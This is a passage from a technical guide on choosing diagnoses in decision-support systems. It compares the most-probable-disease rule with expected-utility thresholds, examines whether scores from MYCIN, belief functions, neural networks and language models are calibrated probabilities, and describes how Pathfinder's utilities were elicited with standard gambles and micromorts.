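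Pauker and Kassirer's better-known article, *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), adds the option of a test and so replaces the single threshold with two. The doctor withholds treatment below the lower threshold, tests first between the two, and treats without testing above the upper one. The 1975 formula applies when no further test is available.

Djulbegovic and colleagues report that clinicians have not widely adopted the model because its thresholds often look implausibly different from the probabilities at which doctors actually treat. One cause they identify is double counting. For example, a doctor may be deciding whether a patient who has had a blood clot should stay on anticoagulants. If the "disease" is another clot, and the harm of leaving it untreated is also another clot, the calculation counts the same event twice, once as a probability and once as a utility.

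Their remedy is to take the tendency to clot as certain and apply the treatment threshold to the risk of another clot. The doctor should treat if that risk exceeds the harm of treatment divided by the share of clots that treatment prevents. For example, if serious bleeding is as bad as a clot, and the drug causes it in 2% of patients and prevents 80% of clots, the threshold is 2.5%. Builders should check for this problem whenever a system predicts future events instead of identifying an existing disease.

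### A guarantee for longer lists

With many diseases, a builder may be unable to state every loss but still know roughly how far apart the losses are. Suppose a correct diagnosis has zero loss and every error has a loss between r_min and r_max. Let p be the probability of the most probable disease.

Naming that disease is wrong with probability 1 − p and then loses at most r_max, so its expected loss is no more than (1 − p)r_max. Naming any other disease is wrong at least whenever the patient has the most probable one, so its expected loss is no less than p × r_min. The top diagnosis is therefore sure to be at least as good as any other if (1 − p)r_max ≤ p × r_min, which rearranges to

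p ≥ r_max / (r_max + r_min)

| Worst error compared with mildest | Probability at which the top diagnosis is sure to be best |
|---|---|
| Equal | 50% |
| 2 times as bad | 67% |
| 5 times | 83% |
| 10 times | 91% |
| 100 times | 99% |

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. It allows for the worst case, in which wrongly naming the top disease is the most serious error and wrongly naming any other is the mildest. If the top disease is the dangerous one, missing it tends to be worse than wrongly naming it. With a loss of 5 for wrongly naming Hodgkin's disease and 70 for missing it, Hodgkin's is the best recommendation at 55%, although the condition requires 93%.

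The condition also leaves out the harm of naming a second disease when the patient has a third. A builder who knows the runner-up's probability q can use a sharper test, (1 − p)r_max ≤ (1 − q)r_min. If the worst error is twice as bad as the mildest and the runner-up has a probability of 10%, the top diagnosis is sure to be best once its probability reaches 55%, instead of 67%. When all errors are equally bad, the sharper test is always met, as the proof for zero-one loss requires.

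Without that extra knowledge, nobody can improve on the simple condition, because all the remaining probability might belong to a single disease that reduces utility by r_max when missed and by r_min when named wrongly. In that case, the top diagnosis stops being best exactly at the stated value.

Very small losses make the guarantee useless. In the lymph-node example, the mildest error loses 0.01 and the worst 70, so the condition requires a probability of 99.99%, although "viral" becomes the best answer at about 96% if the other two diseases remain equally likely. This problem can be avoided by grouping diseases whose confusion hardly matters and applying the condition to the groups. Chan and colleagues reduced 19 kinds of object to six groups this way, so they had to set only 30 losses between groups instead of 342 between kinds. They gave every confusion within a group the same small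 loss, so the network chose the group's most probable member.

### The case for maximum belief, and the reply

The strongest practical argument for the maximum-belief rule is that it needs only the system's degrees of belief. To use expected utility, someone would also have to estimate the loss from each way of mistaking one disease for another, and a list of 60 diseases has 3,540 of these. In *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) identify the growth in this number as an obstacle to using losses with more than two classes. The maximum-belief rule is also easy to explain to a patient ("this is the most likely disease"), and anyone with confirmed diagnoses can count how often it is right.

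A builder might also reasonably prefer to recommend the most believed disease because doing so avoids having to choose between people's values. Jacobs, Keter and colleagues (2023), in *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, asked two groups of postgraduate students, most of them doctors, when to move a patient with HIV to second-line drugs in a poor setting. The groups weighed the harms of each error, and their answers implied thresholds of 24% and 46%. The second group's threshold fell to 42% when it repeated the weighing. For a patient with a 35% chance of needing the drugs, the two groups would have given opposite advice.

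The reply, which follows from Rudner's argument, is that the maximum-belief rule still sets a threshold, at 50%. In Chan and colleagues' terms, the rule assigns the same cost to every error. *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) calls symmetric costs a strong assumption, since missing a disease is often much worse than treating a patient unnecessarily.

If a correct diagnosis carries no loss, the two rules agree for every possible patient only when all errors carry the same loss. When a patient has one of two diseases, each with probability one half, a slight shift in probability toward either disease makes it the most probable. The rules can agree after both shifts only if the two possible errors are equally bad. When a patient has one of three equally probable diseases, the same reasoning requires all three diagnoses to have equal expected losses. Since the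 two errors within each pair of diseases are already equally bad, this is possible only if all the errors among the three carry the same loss.

Chan and colleagues also measured how much the assumption can matter by running the same network with three tables of costs. With equal costs, it found 95.0% of the area that showed people, and 89.9% of the area it marked as people was correct. With costs that put other people's safety first, it found 99.8%, but only 41.1% of the area it marked was correct. With costs that put the car's passenger first, it found 70.1%. The sizes of these changes don't carry over to medicine, because the test used street scenes and Chan and colleagues chose the costs ad hoc. But the results show that the same probabilities can lead to very different outputs when the costs change.

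The reply has force only where somebody treats the system's answer as advice.

### Which rule suits which situation

| Situation | Suitable rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| All errors are about equally bad | Maximum belief | Both rules give the same answer, and this one needs no utilities |
| Coding old records | Maximum belief | Treatment is over, and the aim is to get as many codes right as possible |
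| Labels for research | Maximum belief, with the probabilities kept | Precautionary labels would distort later estimates |
| One disease is clearly in the lead | Either | They must agree once its probability reaches r_max/(r_max + r_min) |
| A rare, treatable emergency | Expected utility | The decision threshold may be a few per cent |
| A toxic treatment | Expected utility | The threshold may be far above 50% |
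| Several diseases with the same treatment | Expected utility, or maximum belief over groups | Dividing a disease into types should not change the treatment |
| Utilities unknown or disputed | Maximum belief, labelled as the most probable disease, plus the break-even ratio of losses | The patient and doctor can supply the values |

The maximum-belief rule can give misleading totals when diagnostic codes are used to count cases. If 100 records each show a 10% chance of one disease and a 90% chance of another, the rule gives all 100 the code for the more common disease. About 90 of the codes will be right, and no other rule can do better, but a hospital that counts them will find no cases of the rarer disease when it should expect ten. Adding up each disease's probabilities across the records gives a better count.

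Emergencies lower the threshold for treatment, and toxic treatments raise it. Jacobs and colleagues note that doctors may treat malaria even when it is fairly improbable, because it can kill quickly, but want to be nearly certain before giving chemotherapy for a suspicious spot on the lung. A system that follows the maximum-belief rule would recommend the malaria drug too rarely and the chemotherapy too often.

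When utilities are disputed, *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* (Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues, 2024) uses the same break-even ratio, (1 − p)/p, that was nine for the patient with a 10% chance of Hodgkin's disease. The paper's example is a healthy 40-year-old woman with bacteria in her urine but no symptoms of infection. She has about a 6% chance of developing symptoms, so antibiotics make sense only if failing to treat is at least 16 times as bad as treating needlessly. Nixon and colleagues can't quantify either harm, but they judge the ratio between them to be well below 16 and recommend waiting, as current guidelines do.

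## Second step: check whether the system's numbers are probabilities, and whether they need to be

In the lymph-node example, treating a patient for Hodgkin's disease is worthwhile once the chance of the disease passes 6.7%. A builder using that threshold has to know whether a system's "0.10" means a 10% chance. Many systems produce numbers between 0 and 1 that don't correspond to chances, and how much harm this does depends on the rule used to choose the diagnosis.

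### What each rule needs from the numbers

To apply the maximum-belief rule, a system needs only scores that are comparable across diseases. As Heckerman notes, they needn't be probabilities.

The main merit of recommending the disease with the highest score is that it makes the fewest errors, but the builder can claim this only if that disease is also the most probable one given the findings. The proof applies to the disease with the highest posterior probability, whatever its score. A system that scored diseases by alphabetical order could still apply the rule, but the proof would not cover its recommendations.

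The expected-utility rule depends on the sizes of the numbers as well as their order. Suppose a system should report 0.80 for a viral infection and 0.10 each for cat-scratch disease and Hodgkin's disease, but it squares each number and rescales the results so they add up to 1.

| | Viral | Cat-scratch | Hodgkin's |
|---|---|---|---|
| True probability | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Expected loss of this diagnosis | 7.05 | 7.008 | 4.5 |
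| Distorted number | 0.970 | 0.015 | 0.015 |
| Expected loss calculated from the distorted numbers | 1.068 | 1.070 | 4.92 |

The viral infection still has the highest degree of belief, so the maximum-belief rule gives the same answer as before. The expected-utility rule switches from "Hodgkin's" to "viral", and the patient's real expected loss rises from 4.5 to 7.05. A user could not see this increase from the output, because the system would report an expected loss of only 1.07.

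Numbers that are too cautious cause the opposite error. If a patient has a 2% chance of Hodgkin's disease and a 98% chance of a viral infection, taking square roots and rescaling turns the 2% into 12.5%. The system would then recommend treatment, which has a real expected loss of 4.9 points, compared with 1.4 for leaving the patient untreated.

Squaring keeps the diseases in the same order because it is applied to all of them. A distortion that differs by disease can also change which disease the maximum-belief rule selects. Suppose a viral infection has probability 0.50 and Hodgkin's disease 0.40, and the system reports the correct probability for the infection but the square root of the probability for Hodgkin's disease. Hodgkin's disease then scores 0.63, and the rule selects it even though it is less probable. Someone who checked one disease at a time might miss the fault, because patients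 with higher scores for Hodgkin's disease would still have it more often.

### Certainty factors: a change in belief mistaken for a belief

MYCIN, a program for identifying the organisms behind infections, attached a number between −1 and 1 to each of its rules. Its creators, Shortliffe and Buchanan, called this number a certainty factor. As Heckerman (2013) stresses in *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors*, another reissue of a paper from the 1980s, it represents how much a finding changes belief in a hypothesis, and not how strong the belief is afterwards. In the original definition, slightly simplified, a finding that raises the probability of a hypothesis from p to q has the certainty factor

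(q − p) / (1 − p)

This is the share of the remaining doubt that the finding removes. If the finding lowers the probability, the divisor is p instead of 1 − p.

Suppose the findings raise the probability of a rare disease from 0.01 to 0.30 and that of a common one from 0.50 to 0.60. The rare disease gets a certainty factor of 0.29 ÷ 0.99, or about 0.29, and the common one gets 0.10 ÷ 0.50, or 0.20. A system that recommends the disease with the highest certainty factor will choose the rare one, even though it is half as probable as the common one. Adams's *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors* gives a similar example, in which a hypothesis that rises from 0.8 to 0.9 has a certainty factor of 0.5 and one that rises from 0.2 to 0.8 has a certainty factor of 0.75.

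Adams adds that this can't happen if all the hypotheses start with the same probability. It also matters less if their starting probabilities are all very low, because the certainty factor is close to q when p is close to zero. Certainty factors are therefore much safer to use for a long list of organisms, each improbable beforehand, than for a list that includes both Hodgkin's disease and common viral infections.

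Schocken and Wang (1992), in *A Comparative Analysis of the Empirical Validity*, cite research with a more favourable result, called ordinal compatibility. It shows that, under certain independence assumptions, certainty factors rank hypotheses in the same order as a simplified form of Bayesian updating. This is consistent with Adams's example if the hypotheses start out equally probable, which Schocken and Wang say most systems assumed when they had no prior probabilities. They also report that most expert systems of the time made little use of the absolute size of their numbers, so those systems needed little more than a correct order.

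Another fault of the original definition is that the final probability depends on the order in which the system considers the findings. Heckerman demonstrates this with a hypothesis that starts at a probability of 0.4 and two findings, one with a certainty factor of 0.7 and the other with −0.5. If the system considers the favourable finding first, the probability rises to 0.82 and then falls to 0.41. If it considers the unfavourable one first, the probability falls to 0.2 and then rises to 0.76. With only two hypotheses, the order in which someone typed in the findings would decide which one the system recommended.

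MYCIN avoided this by combining the factors with a separate formula, which gives 0.4 for these two findings in either order. But applying a factor of 0.4 to the starting probability gives 0.64, which matches neither of the results above, so the formula was inconsistent with the definition.

Heckerman solved this by reinterpreting the certainty factor using the likelihood ratio λ, which is the probability of the finding if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. In one version, the certainty factor equals (λ − 1)/(λ + 1). The system then multiplies the odds of the hypothesis by λ for each finding, and the order does not matter. In the example, the factors 0.7 and −0.5 correspond to likelihood ratios of 5.67 and 0.33, and the probability ends at 0.56 in either order.

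This removes the dependence on order, but the certainty factor still measures a change in belief. The rise from 0.01 to 0.30 has a likelihood ratio of about 42 and a new certainty factor of 0.95, while the rise from 0.50 to 0.60 has a ratio of 1.5 and a factor of 0.20. The rare disease now scores higher by an even wider margin. To find out which disease is more probable, the system has to multiply each disease's prior odds by its likelihood ratio.

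The reinterpretation also assumes that the findings are independent both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false. Heckerman shows that this assumption generally fails if the list contains more than two mutually exclusive hypotheses, as most lists of diseases do. His 1988 paper illustrates a possible consequence with a thought experiment in which three diseases start out equally probable. Each of a series of findings has a probability of 0.8 given the first disease, 0.6 given the second and 0.2 given the third.

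After ten such findings, Bayes' theorem gives the first disease a probability of 0.95 and the second 0.05. If the system updates each disease separately by its likelihood ratio and then rescales the results to add up to 1, it gets 0.57 and 0.43. The maximum-belief rule picks the first disease either way. But if the second disease is Hodgkin's, its correct probability of 5% is below the 6.7% threshold, while the system's figure of 43% is far above it.

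### Belief functions

Some findings point to a group of diseases without favouring any of its members. Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed a theory of belief functions that can represent such evidence directly. It distributes a total mass of 1 over sets of diseases as well as single diseases.

Suppose the evidence assigns a mass of 0.4 to viral infection and 0.5 to the set containing cat-scratch disease and Hodgkin's disease. The remaining 0.1 stays on the whole list of diseases because the evidence doesn't narrow it further. The belief in a disease is the mass assigned to it alone, and its plausibility is all the mass that could belong to it.

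| | Belief | Plausibility | Probability under Smets's conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viral infection | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.433 |
| Cat-scratch disease | 0 | 0.6 | 0.283 |
| Hodgkin's disease | 0 | 0.6 | 0.283 |

The maximum-belief rule is ambiguous here because the viral infection has the highest belief, but the other two diseases have higher plausibility. We can't apply the expected-utility rule without a single probability for each disease. The chance of Hodgkin's disease could be anything from 0 to 0.6, a range that includes the treatment threshold.

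Philippe Smets proposed keeping the belief function while evidence comes in and converting it to probabilities only when someone has to decide. The conversion divides the mass of each set equally among its members, so Hodgkin's disease gets half of 0.5 and a third of 0.1, for a probability of 0.283. Naming Hodgkin's disease then has an expected loss of 3.6, compared with 20.0 for naming "viral", so the expected-utility rule recommends treatment. Smets converted to probabilities because a person who must bet, or act as if betting, needs numbers that obey the laws of probability. Otherwise an opponent could offer that person a set of bets on which they are sure to lose overall.

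The equal division makes the result depend on how the builder lists the diseases. If the builder replaces Hodgkin's disease with its nine types, the set that held two diseases now holds ten, nine of them types of Hodgkin's. The combined probability of Hodgkin's rises from 0.28 to 0.53, although the evidence is the same. A builder who uses Smets's conversion therefore has to choose the list with special care, even when all the types share a treatment.

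Pathfinder's first method was much cruder. Its developers took the idea of combining masses from Dempster and Shafer but gave each disease a separate calculation. The score for a disease was

1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)(1 − s₃)…

where each s is the probability of the disease given one of the findings. Heckerman, who had helped to develop it, later called it the naive Dempster–Shafer method and identified two faults. Every s includes the prior probability, so the method counts the prior again with each finding. And a finding that rules out a disease has an s of zero, which leaves the score where it was.

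These faults can also put diseases in the wrong order. Suppose a common disease has a prior probability of 0.30 and none of ten findings affects it. Its score is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 0.97. A rare disease has a prior probability of 0.01, one finding raises its probability to 0.60, and the other nine are neutral. Its score is 0.63, so the maximum-belief rule selects the common disease, which is half as probable. In Heckerman's later comparison, this method did much worse than the methods based on probability.

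### Scores from neural networks and language models

A neural network that classifies diseases usually computes a raw number for each disease, then applies a function called softmax, which makes the numbers positive and scales them to add up to 1. Raw numbers of 2, 1 and 0 become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Doubling the raw numbers changes the output to 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. This has the same effect as squaring the original outputs and rescaling them, so the distortion in the table at the start of this step can easily occur in practice.

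*Decisions* (2025), a chapter of an online course, warns that positive numbers adding up to 1 aren't necessarily probabilities. Its example has a mild, an intermediate and an intensive treatment for one disease. The mild one shortens a patient's life by four years if the disease is present and not at all if it is absent. The intensive one does the reverse, and the intermediate one shortens life by a year in both cases. The mild treatment is best below a 25% chance of disease, the intensive one above 75%, and the intermediate one in between.

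The chapter then examines the scores of a random forest, a program that combines the votes of many decision trees. Scores between 0.5 and 0.75 corresponded to actual probabilities of roughly 75% to 90%. A clinician who treated such a score as a probability would choose the intermediate treatment when the intensive one was better, and at a 90% chance of disease the patient would lose about seven months of life on average. How often this mistake happened would depend on how many patients had scores in that range.

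One number a language model can provide is the probability it assigns to the words of an answer. Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*, warn in their subtitle that "next-word probability is not pre-test probability". The model's probabilities are for text, and the same disease can have several names. If "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" each get 0.3 and "pneumonia" gets 0.4, pneumonia has the highest score, although the two names for a heart attack total 0.6. A second option is to ask the model how confident it is. A third is to use a decision model, a recent kind of system that returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text.

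### How well calibrated are current systems?

A system's probabilities are calibrated if, among cases given probability p, a share p have the disease. If 200 patients each get a 10% probability of Hodgkin's disease, about 20 of them should have it. Researchers often summarise departures from calibration as the expected calibration error. They group answers by confidence, measure the gap between average confidence and the share of correct answers in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight.

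Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) asked six language models 2,000 medical exam questions and had them rate their confidence from 0 to 100 (*Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*). The average calibration error ranged from 6 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to nearly 13 for GPT-4o. Gemini 2.5 came second in accuracy but fifth in calibration. The error varied more by subject than by model, averaging 4 points for questions about skin and 14 for social and preventive medicine.

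Word probabilities may do somewhat better than stated confidence. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* compares the two on 2,487 US exam questions using the Brier score, the average squared difference between a probability and the actual outcome (1 or 0). Lower scores are better, and word probabilities had the lower score for every model. The difference was small for GPT-4o, 0.09 against 0.10, and all the models tended towards overconfidence.

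Good calibration on exam questions doesn't reliably carry over to diagnosis. Madrid-García, Benavent and colleagues (2026), in *Decision and System One models in rheumatology*, tested Jev, a decision model, on 172 exam questions and on 52 written cases with between 5 and 18 candidate diagnoses. On the exam, Jev's average probability for its chosen answer matched its accuracy of 92% to 93%. On the cases, the average probability was 66%, but only half the answers were right. When Jev gave its answer a probability of at least 0.90, it was right 98.5% of the time on the exam and 84.6% on the cases. The 84.6% is a rough figure because it comes from only 13 answers, but a builder relying on the exam results would have expected almost no errors among them.

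All these studies check the confidence in the chosen answer. This suits a team that wants to know when to trust a system's top diagnosis, but the expected-utility rule often depends on the small probabilities further down the list. If a system gives "viral" 0.80 and is right in 80% of such cases, it passes this check whether the patient's chance of Hodgkin's disease is 10% or 1%. *Uncertainty-Aware Calibrated Clinical Text Classification with Large Language Models* (2025) treats calibrated probabilities for every listed disease as a practical requirement. Checking calibration for a rare disease takes many patients, because a thousand patients with a true 1% chance will include only about ten cases.

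Calibration alone isn't enough either. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a model is perfectly calibrated if it always states a confidence equal to its overall accuracy, but that this doesn't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. In a clinic where 10% of patients have Hodgkin's disease, a system that gave everyone a 10% chance of having it would be calibrated, and the expected-utility rule would recommend treating everyone.

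Different measures can therefore favour different systems. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Multimodal Large Language Models* compares Claude and Gemini on four blistering diseases of the mouth. Claude had the better Brier score, 0.047 against 0.056, but a much larger expected calibration error, 0.251 against 0.083. Plausibly, Claude distinguished the diseases better, but its numbers matched the observed frequencies less closely. If so, a builder willing to correct the numbers might do better with Claude, while one who planned to use them unchanged might prefer Gemini.

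### Do the numbers fit together?

Even a calibrated system can give probabilities that contradict each other. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, asked Jev about 160 items, each with three possible labels of which exactly one applied. The items came from biomedical research questions and from a test of whether one sentence follows from another. When asked about each label separately, Jev gave three probabilities that added up to 1.14 on average. Someone who used these probabilities as prices for three bets, each paying 1 if its label was correct, would spend 1.14 on average and always get back 1.

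Jev's probability for a label also depended on the form of the question, differing by 0.09 on average between a yes/no question and a choice among all three labels. With a treatment threshold of 6.7%, a difference of that size could change whether a patient gets chemotherapy. The language model Qwen3.8-27B did considerably worse when Li and colleagues read off the probability of its first word. In 196 of 480 pairs of questions, it rejected both a statement and its negation.

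Rescaling makes such numbers add up to 1, but it doesn't show which of two conflicting answers was closer to the truth. It is safer to choose one form of question, use it for every patient and check the system's calibration on it.

The order of the findings, a problem for certainty factors, can also affect language models. Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, revealed 1,050 cases to nine models one finding at a time and let each model decide when to give a diagnosis. Rearranging the early findings changed 29% to 53% of the outcomes. But when a model waited until it had enough evidence in both orders, its probabilities for the ten candidate diseases were nearly the same. Much of the instability therefore came from how the models acted on their beliefs, including when they chose to stop, so better probabilities alone would not remove it.

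### Recalibration

A builder can often correct a system's numbers without changing the system. The method treats the output like the result of a laboratory test, whose meaning doctors learn by seeing how often patients with that result have the disease. Dyrland, Lundervold and Porta Mana (2022), in *A probability calibrator for machine-learning classifiers*, describe the procedure:

1. Train the system as usual.
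2. Run it on further cases whose true answers are known, and record its scores.
3. Estimate the probability of each class at each score, and save the resulting curve.
4. For a new case, look up the probability on the curve and apply the expected-utility rule.

The second step must use cases that the system was not trained on. Training adjusts the system's scores to fit the known answers, so its scores on the training cases make it look more reliable than it will be with new patients.

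Dyrland and colleagues tried this on a drug-discovery task that classified molecules as active or inactive. A random forest score of 0.3 corresponded to a 40% chance that a molecule was active, a score of 0.5 to about 75%, and a score of 1 to 92%.

They then chose utilities that heavily penalized missing an active molecule, which put the threshold for calling a molecule active at about 4.8%. A neural network using its usual method missed 65 of 326 active molecules and wrongly flagged 73 inactive ones. With recalibrated probabilities and the expected-utility rule, it missed 12 and wrongly flagged 380, which raised the average utility per molecule from about 1.44 to 1.64. Another set of utilities required a probability above 95% before calling a molecule active. Neither program's recalibrated probabilities reached that level, so the best policy was to call every molecule inactive without using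 the programs.

The correction holds only for cases like those that produced the curve. Suppose the curve comes from a hospital where 10% of patients have Hodgkin's disease, and a clinic where 1% have it adopts the system. If patients with the disease show the same mix of findings in both places, and so do patients without it, a patient with a 40% chance according to the curve has a chance of about 5.7% at the clinic, just below the treatment threshold. The builder can adjust for this by multiplying the odds by the clinic's prior odds divided by the hospital's, but has to know how common the disease is in both places.

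If nobody has the data to recalibrate, the system can at least avoid presenting its scores as probabilities. *Aletheia* (2026) describes a system for clinics with few resources that ranks the possible diseases and shows a bar and a severity label for each. The designers assumed that clinicians would read any printed probability as a real one. The severity label draws attention to dangerous diseases low on the list, but the clinician still has to guess whether the second disease has a 30% or a 1% chance, and treatment may depend on the difference.

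### Frequencies and personal beliefs

A probability of 10% can mean that ten in every hundred patients like this one have the disease, or it can measure how strongly a particular doctor or expert believes that this patient has it. The formula for expected utility is the same in both cases, but the numbers can come from different sources and be shown wrong in different ways.

Richard von Mises, who defended the frequency interpretation, held that a single event has no probability outside a series of similar events. But a patient belongs to many such series. The frequency of Hodgkin's disease may differ among people of the patient's age, people with the patient's symptoms and people who share both, and the narrowest group may contain only the patient. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti instead understood probability as a person's degree of belief, shown by the bets the person would accept. Most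 of Pathfinder's probabilities were degrees of belief.

In an exercise in *Decisions*, the choice of interpretation seems to matter. The clinician knows that the patient belongs to one of two groups, one in which 10% have the disease and one in which 90% do, and thinks the two groups equally likely. The mild treatment is best for the first group and the intensive treatment for the second, so the intermediate treatment is best for neither. But the clinician's overall probability of disease is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.90 = 0.50, and at that probability the intermediate treatment loses one year on average, while each of the others loses two.

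Someone who accepts only frequencies would need to know how often such patients come from each group before doing this sum, while someone who accepts personal probabilities can do it straight away. The second approach is more useful when a decision can't wait, because the doctor has to choose a treatment with or without a number.

A builder who reads the system's numbers as beliefs still has to check their calibration by comparing them with observed frequencies, just as one who reads them as frequencies would. An expert's probabilities can obey every law of probability and still be far too high. If only 2% of the patients given a 10% chance of a disease have it, decisions based on the 10% will do needless harm.

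### Using the losses without a probability for each patient

A builder who trusts the losses but not the probabilities can use past cases to tune the cut-off directly. Suppose a hospital has scores for 1,000 patients, of whom 100 turned out to have Hodgkin's disease. The losses are again 70 points for a missed case and 5 for a false alarm. The counts below are invented.

| Treat if the score is above | Cases missed | False alarms | Total loss |
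|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40 | 20 | 2,900 |
| 0.2 | 10 | 200 | 1,700 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 450 | 2,600 |

Of these three cut-offs, 0.2 is the best, and choosing it doesn't require knowing what chance of disease a score of 0.2 represents. The score only has to rank patients well, so that those with higher scores have the disease more often. The maximum-belief rule instead needs a good ranking of the diseases within each patient, and a system may do well at only one of these rankings.

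*Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) states the general condition for the best cut-off. Lowering the cut-off catches more cases but causes more false alarms. At the best point, the gain in the share of cases caught, divided by the rise in the share of healthy patients treated, equals

(harm ÷ benefit) × (1 ÷ odds of the disease)

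In the example, this is (5 ÷ 70) × 9, or 0.64. Moving from 0.5 to 0.2 catches another 30% of the cases and treats another 20% of the healthy patients. That ratio is 1.5, which is above 0.64, so the move is worthwhile. Moving further to 0.1 is not worthwhile, because the ratio for that step is only 0.18.

If the chance of disease rises steadily with the score, the best cut-off is the score at which that chance equals the decision threshold. Finding the best cut-off for every possible ratio of losses therefore also recalibrates the system. Finding it for only one ratio takes less work, but the team must go back to the old cases for a new cut-off when a patient weighs the errors differently or the disease becomes more common.

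When there are many diseases, one cut-off is not enough, and cost-sensitive training may be more practical. Ordinary training may penalize every wrong label equally, whereas cost-sensitive training uses the loss L(i,j) as the penalty for naming disease j when the patient has disease i, so the program learns to make recommendations with a low average loss. With enough suitable cases and a flexible enough program, these recommendations should approach those of the expected-utility rule.

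*Decisions* argues that any program that outputs a single answer must internally calculate probabilities and maximise expected utility, at least approximately. That seems too strong, because a tuned cut-off can produce the right treatment from a score that is not a probability, and a program trained on losses can similarly learn which recommendation suits which findings.

Training on losses has two drawbacks. The program outputs advice, which may include no usable estimate of how likely each disease is. The training also builds in the values of whoever wrote the table of losses. If a patient dreads chemotherapy more than the table allows for, the builder would have to train the program again to get a recommendation that reflects this.

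A team could train the system on past patients' outcomes, such as survival, instead of writing a table, but hospital records show only the result of the treatment each patient received. If doctors gave a strong drug mainly to the sickest patients, more of those patients will have died, and a program trained on the raw records may rate the drug as harmful. A randomised trial avoids this problem. Without one, the team has to adjust for how ill the patients were, and can do so only as far as the records show it.

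## Third step: obtain the utilities

The expected-utility rule needs the table of utilities, U(i,j), as well as probabilities. No laboratory test measures how bad a needless course of chemotherapy is, so someone has to fill in the table by judgement. Heckerman and the pathologist who supplied Pathfinder's medical knowledge did this for two versions of the program.

### The question put to the expert

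For each pair of diseases, Heckerman asked the expert how undesirable it would be to have disease i and get diagnosis j. The expert rated serious mistakes by the risk of death he would take to escape them. For example, if he had Hodgkin's disease and his doctors had diagnosed a viral infection, what chance of immediate, painless death would he accept to be healthy again?

Decision analysts call this type of question a standard gamble. *Patient preferences for drug therapy in inflammatory arthritis* describes the general form, in which a person chooses between staying in a given state of health for life and taking a gamble that ends in either full health or immediate death. The interviewer varies the chance of death until the person finds the two options equally good. A related method, the time trade-off, offers a shorter life in full health instead of a gamble.

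The answer to a standard gamble is already a utility. Suppose health has utility 0 and death has utility −1. If a person finds an outcome exactly as bad as a chance q of death, the outcome has the same expected utility as the gamble:

U(outcome) = (1 − q) × 0 + q × (−1) = −q

Someone who cared only about survival would accept a 10% chance of death to avoid having Hodgkin's disease that is correctly diagnosed, and about an 80% chance to avoid having it misdiagnosed as a viral infection. The difference between these percentages is the loss of 70 in the lymph-node example.

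### Micromorts and minor harms

The standard gamble works badly for small harms because few people can tell whether two weeks of antibiotics are as bad as a five-in-a-million or a fifty-in-a-million chance of death. Heckerman therefore asked what the expert would pay to avoid a minor harm, and converted the sum into micromorts (one-in-a-million chances of death).

The conversion also requires the price the expert puts on a small risk of death. In the first version, his answers implied $10 per micromort. He would pay $100 to avoid several weeks of unnecessary antibiotics, so the antibiotics counted as 10 micromorts.

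At $10 per micromort, avoiding a risk of 100 micromorts is worth $1,000. At the same rate, certain death would be priced at $10 million, which would mean the expert would let someone kill him for that sum. Heckerman calls such conclusions absurd. He relied on a model by the decision analyst Ronald Howard, in which the price is proportional to the risk only for small risks, typically below one in 1,000. In that model, some risks of death are too high for a person to accept for any amount of money.

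The limit makes sense because people have little use for money after they die, so a payment is worth less to someone who is more likely to die. People also can't pay more than they own to avoid a risk. When the risks are small, the sums are modest and the person will almost certainly live to spend the money, so each extra micromort has about the same price.

In the lymph-node example, death is a loss of 100 points, so one point equals 10,000 micromorts, where a micromort is a one-in-a-million chance of death. Needless antibiotics are a loss of 0.01 points, or 100 micromorts, which is small enough to price in money. Needless cancer treatment is a loss of 50,000 micromorts, and a missed case of Hodgkin's disease is a loss of 700,000. These are too large to price that way, so a builder should ask what risk of death people would accept to avoid them.

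The price of a micromort was a rough estimate. Heckerman asked the expert about risks between one in 20 and one in 1,000, none of which is below the usual limit for the conversion. The answers fitted a constant price only to within a factor of two. The price also came from a healthy man, whereas Pathfinder's patients are ill. If the true price were twice as high, every harm measured in money would count for half as much relative to the harms measured directly.

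### Reducing the number of judgements

The first version covered 51 diseases, so the full table had 51², or 2,601, entries. The expert grouped diseases that had the same treatment and prognosis, such as all nine types of Hodgkin's disease. This left 26 groups and 26², or 676, entries.

He then ranked the 26 entries for correct diagnoses by how undesirable they were and put a dollar amount on each. He changed the ranking considerably once he had to give amounts. About halfway through, he said, "The dollar is forcing me to think very carefully!" A builder who asks only for a ranking may therefore get one that the expert would change if asked for amounts.

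For each of the 650 possible mistakes, the expert found the most similar entry he had already completed and adjusted it. For example, if a patient with sinus hyperplasia, another lymph-node disease, is diagnosed with cat-scratch disease, the only difference from a correct diagnosis is that the patient takes unnecessary antibiotics. The expert therefore subtracted 10 micromorts from the utility of a correct diagnosis.

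*Probabilistic Similarity Networks* (Heckerman, 1991) describes the table for a later version. The expert now priced a micromort at $20, so a harm worth $100 counted as only 5 micromorts.

| | First version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Diseases | 51 | About 60 |
| Entries in the full table | 2,601 | About 3,600 |
| Groups | 26 | 36 |
| Entries after grouping | 676 | 1,296 |
| Price of a micromort | $10 | $20 |

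For the later version, Heckerman and the expert also built many entries from separate parts: how bad the disease is when treated correctly, how much harm a delay in treatment does, and how much harm the treatment does to someone who doesn't need it. This spared them more than 80% of the direct judgements. The whole utility model took about 60 hours to build, which cost about $24,000 at the combined rate of $400 an hour that Heckerman assumed for himself and the expert.

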